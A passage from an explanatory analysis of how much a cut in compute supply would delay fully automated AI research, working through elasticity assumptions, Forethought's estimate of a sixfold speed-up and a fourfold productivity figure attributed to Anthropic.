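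The effect of a supply cut therefore depends heavily on the disputed elasticity. If researchers and frontier experiments are perfect complements, artificial researchers can't raise the pace, and the cut delays the project by more than three years. Even a moderate elasticity would remove most of the cut's effect. At the manufacturing estimate of about 0.7, research could in principle approach six times its usual pace, and the cut would lengthen the wait by only about a sixth, or perhaps by half if experiments determine the pace.

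Forethought gives a 60% chance of three years of progress fitting into one, which would mean software improving a little over six times as fast as usual. At that pace, if Forethought's assumptions hold, a supply cut that began once research was fully automated would delay a thousandfold gain by less than two months. Nothing measured by autumn 2026 came close to that pace. If Anthropic's fourfold figure were accurate and staff made up a third of research costs, algorithms would improve about 1.6 times as fast as usual, and a supply cut would still lengthen the wait for a thousandfold gain by more than half.

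A cut that came earlier would do more, because it would also postpone the automation of research.
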